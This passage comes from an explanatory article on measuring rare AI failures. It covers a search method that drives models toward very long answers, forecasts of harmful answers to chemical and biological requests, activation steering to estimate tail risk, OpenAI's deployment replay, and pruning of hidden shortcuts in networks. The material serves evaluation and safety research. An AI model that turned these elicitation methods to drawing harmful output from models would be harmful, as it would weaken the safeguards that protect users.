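Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the minimum length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.034%. This took 3,700 queries, while ordinary sampling would have needed about 9,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one such answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

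The choice of prompts had a very large effect. The table shows the estimated share of prompts that led to such long answers, for each model whose token codes shaped the prompts.

| Model under test | Its own codes | Codes from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Eshra and colleagues present these figures as comparisons under controlled conditions, not as rates that users would experience. This caution is well justified, because token strings chosen this way hardly resemble real requests, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them. The researchers found that the estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in the four settings where they compared the two, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

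RareTrap also depends on near misses. For example, a prompt that leads to 8,000 tokens is a good starting point for finding one that leads to 20,000. If each of the ten flags lowered an applicant's score a little, about 13 rounds, or roughly 13,000 queries, would be enough to reach the case with all ten on. But the loan model's score stays the same until both flags are on. If a ten-flag rule worked like that, there would be no smaller changes in score to guide the search, and the outsider would do better with coin tosses.

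### Forecasting from near misses

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both harmless and harmful answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to predict failures that have not happened yet. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows a given behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest values in a small test.

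In their formula, the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75, so the formula forecasts a highest probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for 10,000 prompts and about 2% for 100,000.

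In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure. The 900 prompts came from the same distribution as the rest, which an outsider who invents prompts can't ensure. In most of the tests, they also read probabilities directly from the model. Someone who sees only answers would have to send every prompt many times to estimate these probabilities.

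Repeating prompts is still worthwhile. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An outsider who sends each prompt once would therefore miss most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

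Angell and colleagues reduce the computation needed by importance sampling over answers instead of prompts. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's weights, and even innocent rewording of a request could change the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude.

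A developer with real conversations can avoid inventing prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model and counts the bad answers. The test covered about 1.3 million conversations and four models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. In six of nine categories of disallowed content, this method gave better estimates than deliberately challenging prompts did.

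Even this method has a limit on how rare a behaviour it can detect, which AlgeriaTech gives as one case in 200,000 messages. By the 3/*p* rule, seeing a behaviour of that frequency takes about 600,000 messages, so the limit is plausible for a test of this size. According to OpenAI's web page on the method, *Deployment Simulation*, targeted tests are better for severe risks that occur less often. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, so they face the usual problem of choosing prompts.

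### Pruning strategies nobody has checked

A buyer who has a model's weights can also reduce the harm from failures that nobody has found. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) considers a user who receives a trained network and has only a small dataset. The network does well on these data, and the explanations look sensible. But during training it learned a shortcut, such as relying on a source tag. No picture in the user's dataset has a tag, so the user could inspect every explanation without finding anything wrong.

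Their method weakens the parts of the network that the user's data never activate. Take a connection with weight *w*₀ that carries the activation *a* of one unit to the next layer. In simplified form, the method chooses the new weight *w* that minimises

E[*a*²] × (*w* − *w*₀)² + λ*w*²,

where E[*a*²] is the average squared activation over the user's data. The first term keeps the explanations on those data close to what they were. The second makes the network less sensitive to everything, and λ sets its importance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

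*w* = *w*₀ × E[*a*²] / (E[*a*²] + λ).

With λ = 0.1, a unit with an average squared activation of 1 keeps 91% of its weight, while one that never activates on the user's data keeps none. A unit with an activation of 1 in one picture out of 100 and 0 in the rest keeps only 9%. The method therefore also weakens strategies that are sound but rare.

A single unit may contribute to both a good strategy and a shortcut. An extended version therefore applies the same rule to combinations of units that vary together in the user's data.

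Linhardt and colleagues tested both versions with up to 700 different correctly classified pictures per class, none of which contained the shortcut. They then added the shortcut to every test picture, whatever its class:

- On handwritten digits, where a small mark had been a sign of an eight, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy. After pruning, the mark made almost no difference.
- On skin lesions, where coloured patches had been a sign of a harmless mole, the extended version was the only method that raised accuracy on marked pictures by more than 10 percentage points. Retraining the network on clean pictures barely helped.
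- On cartons with watermarks, the extended version did best in two of three comparisons.
- On mountain bikes with a grey frame around the picture, no method improved on the original.

The user can't measure how much a hidden shortcut still matters, so they have no direct way to choose λ. In these tests, the researchers used the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on the user's own data by at most 5%. Measuring that accuracy requires correct labels for the data.

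The method would be more useful to the hospital that bought a diagnostic model than to a regulator, who has to describe the model the bank actually uses. Pruning based on synthetic inputs would also be risky. In the earlier example network, which has a unit for "both flags on", independent draws would activate that unit in only 0.25% of inputs, so with λ = 0.1 the unit would keep about 2% of its weight. That would be useful if the flag rule is a leftover mistake, but harmful if it is a working fraud check.

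### Regions that real records never reach

Synthetic inputs can reveal some failures that real records miss. If the loan model refused applicants with exactly one flag on instead of both, an auditor with every customer record would never see such a refusal, because no applicant in the bank's data has exactly one flag on. Independent draws turn on exactly one flag in 9.5% of inputs, so 31 draws would give a 95% chance of finding the rule.

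A failure like this harms nobody today, but it could matter if the bank changed its procedures. For example, a new online address check might fail for some online applicants, and the two flags would no longer coincide. Wu and Hilton study rare outputs for a similar reason, since behaviour that rarely appears in training can become common when the inputs change.

With a table of features, an outsider can test for such failures systematically. If the model has 20 yes/no features, the outsider can start from one ordinary applicant with every flag off and turn on each of the 190 pairs, then each of the 1,140 sets of three, using one query per combination. Repeating this for a few applicants with different finances would find the bank's flag rule without assuming anything about how often the flags occur together. The outsider should report these failures without estimating what share of applicants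 they affect, and ask the bank how many customers are affected.
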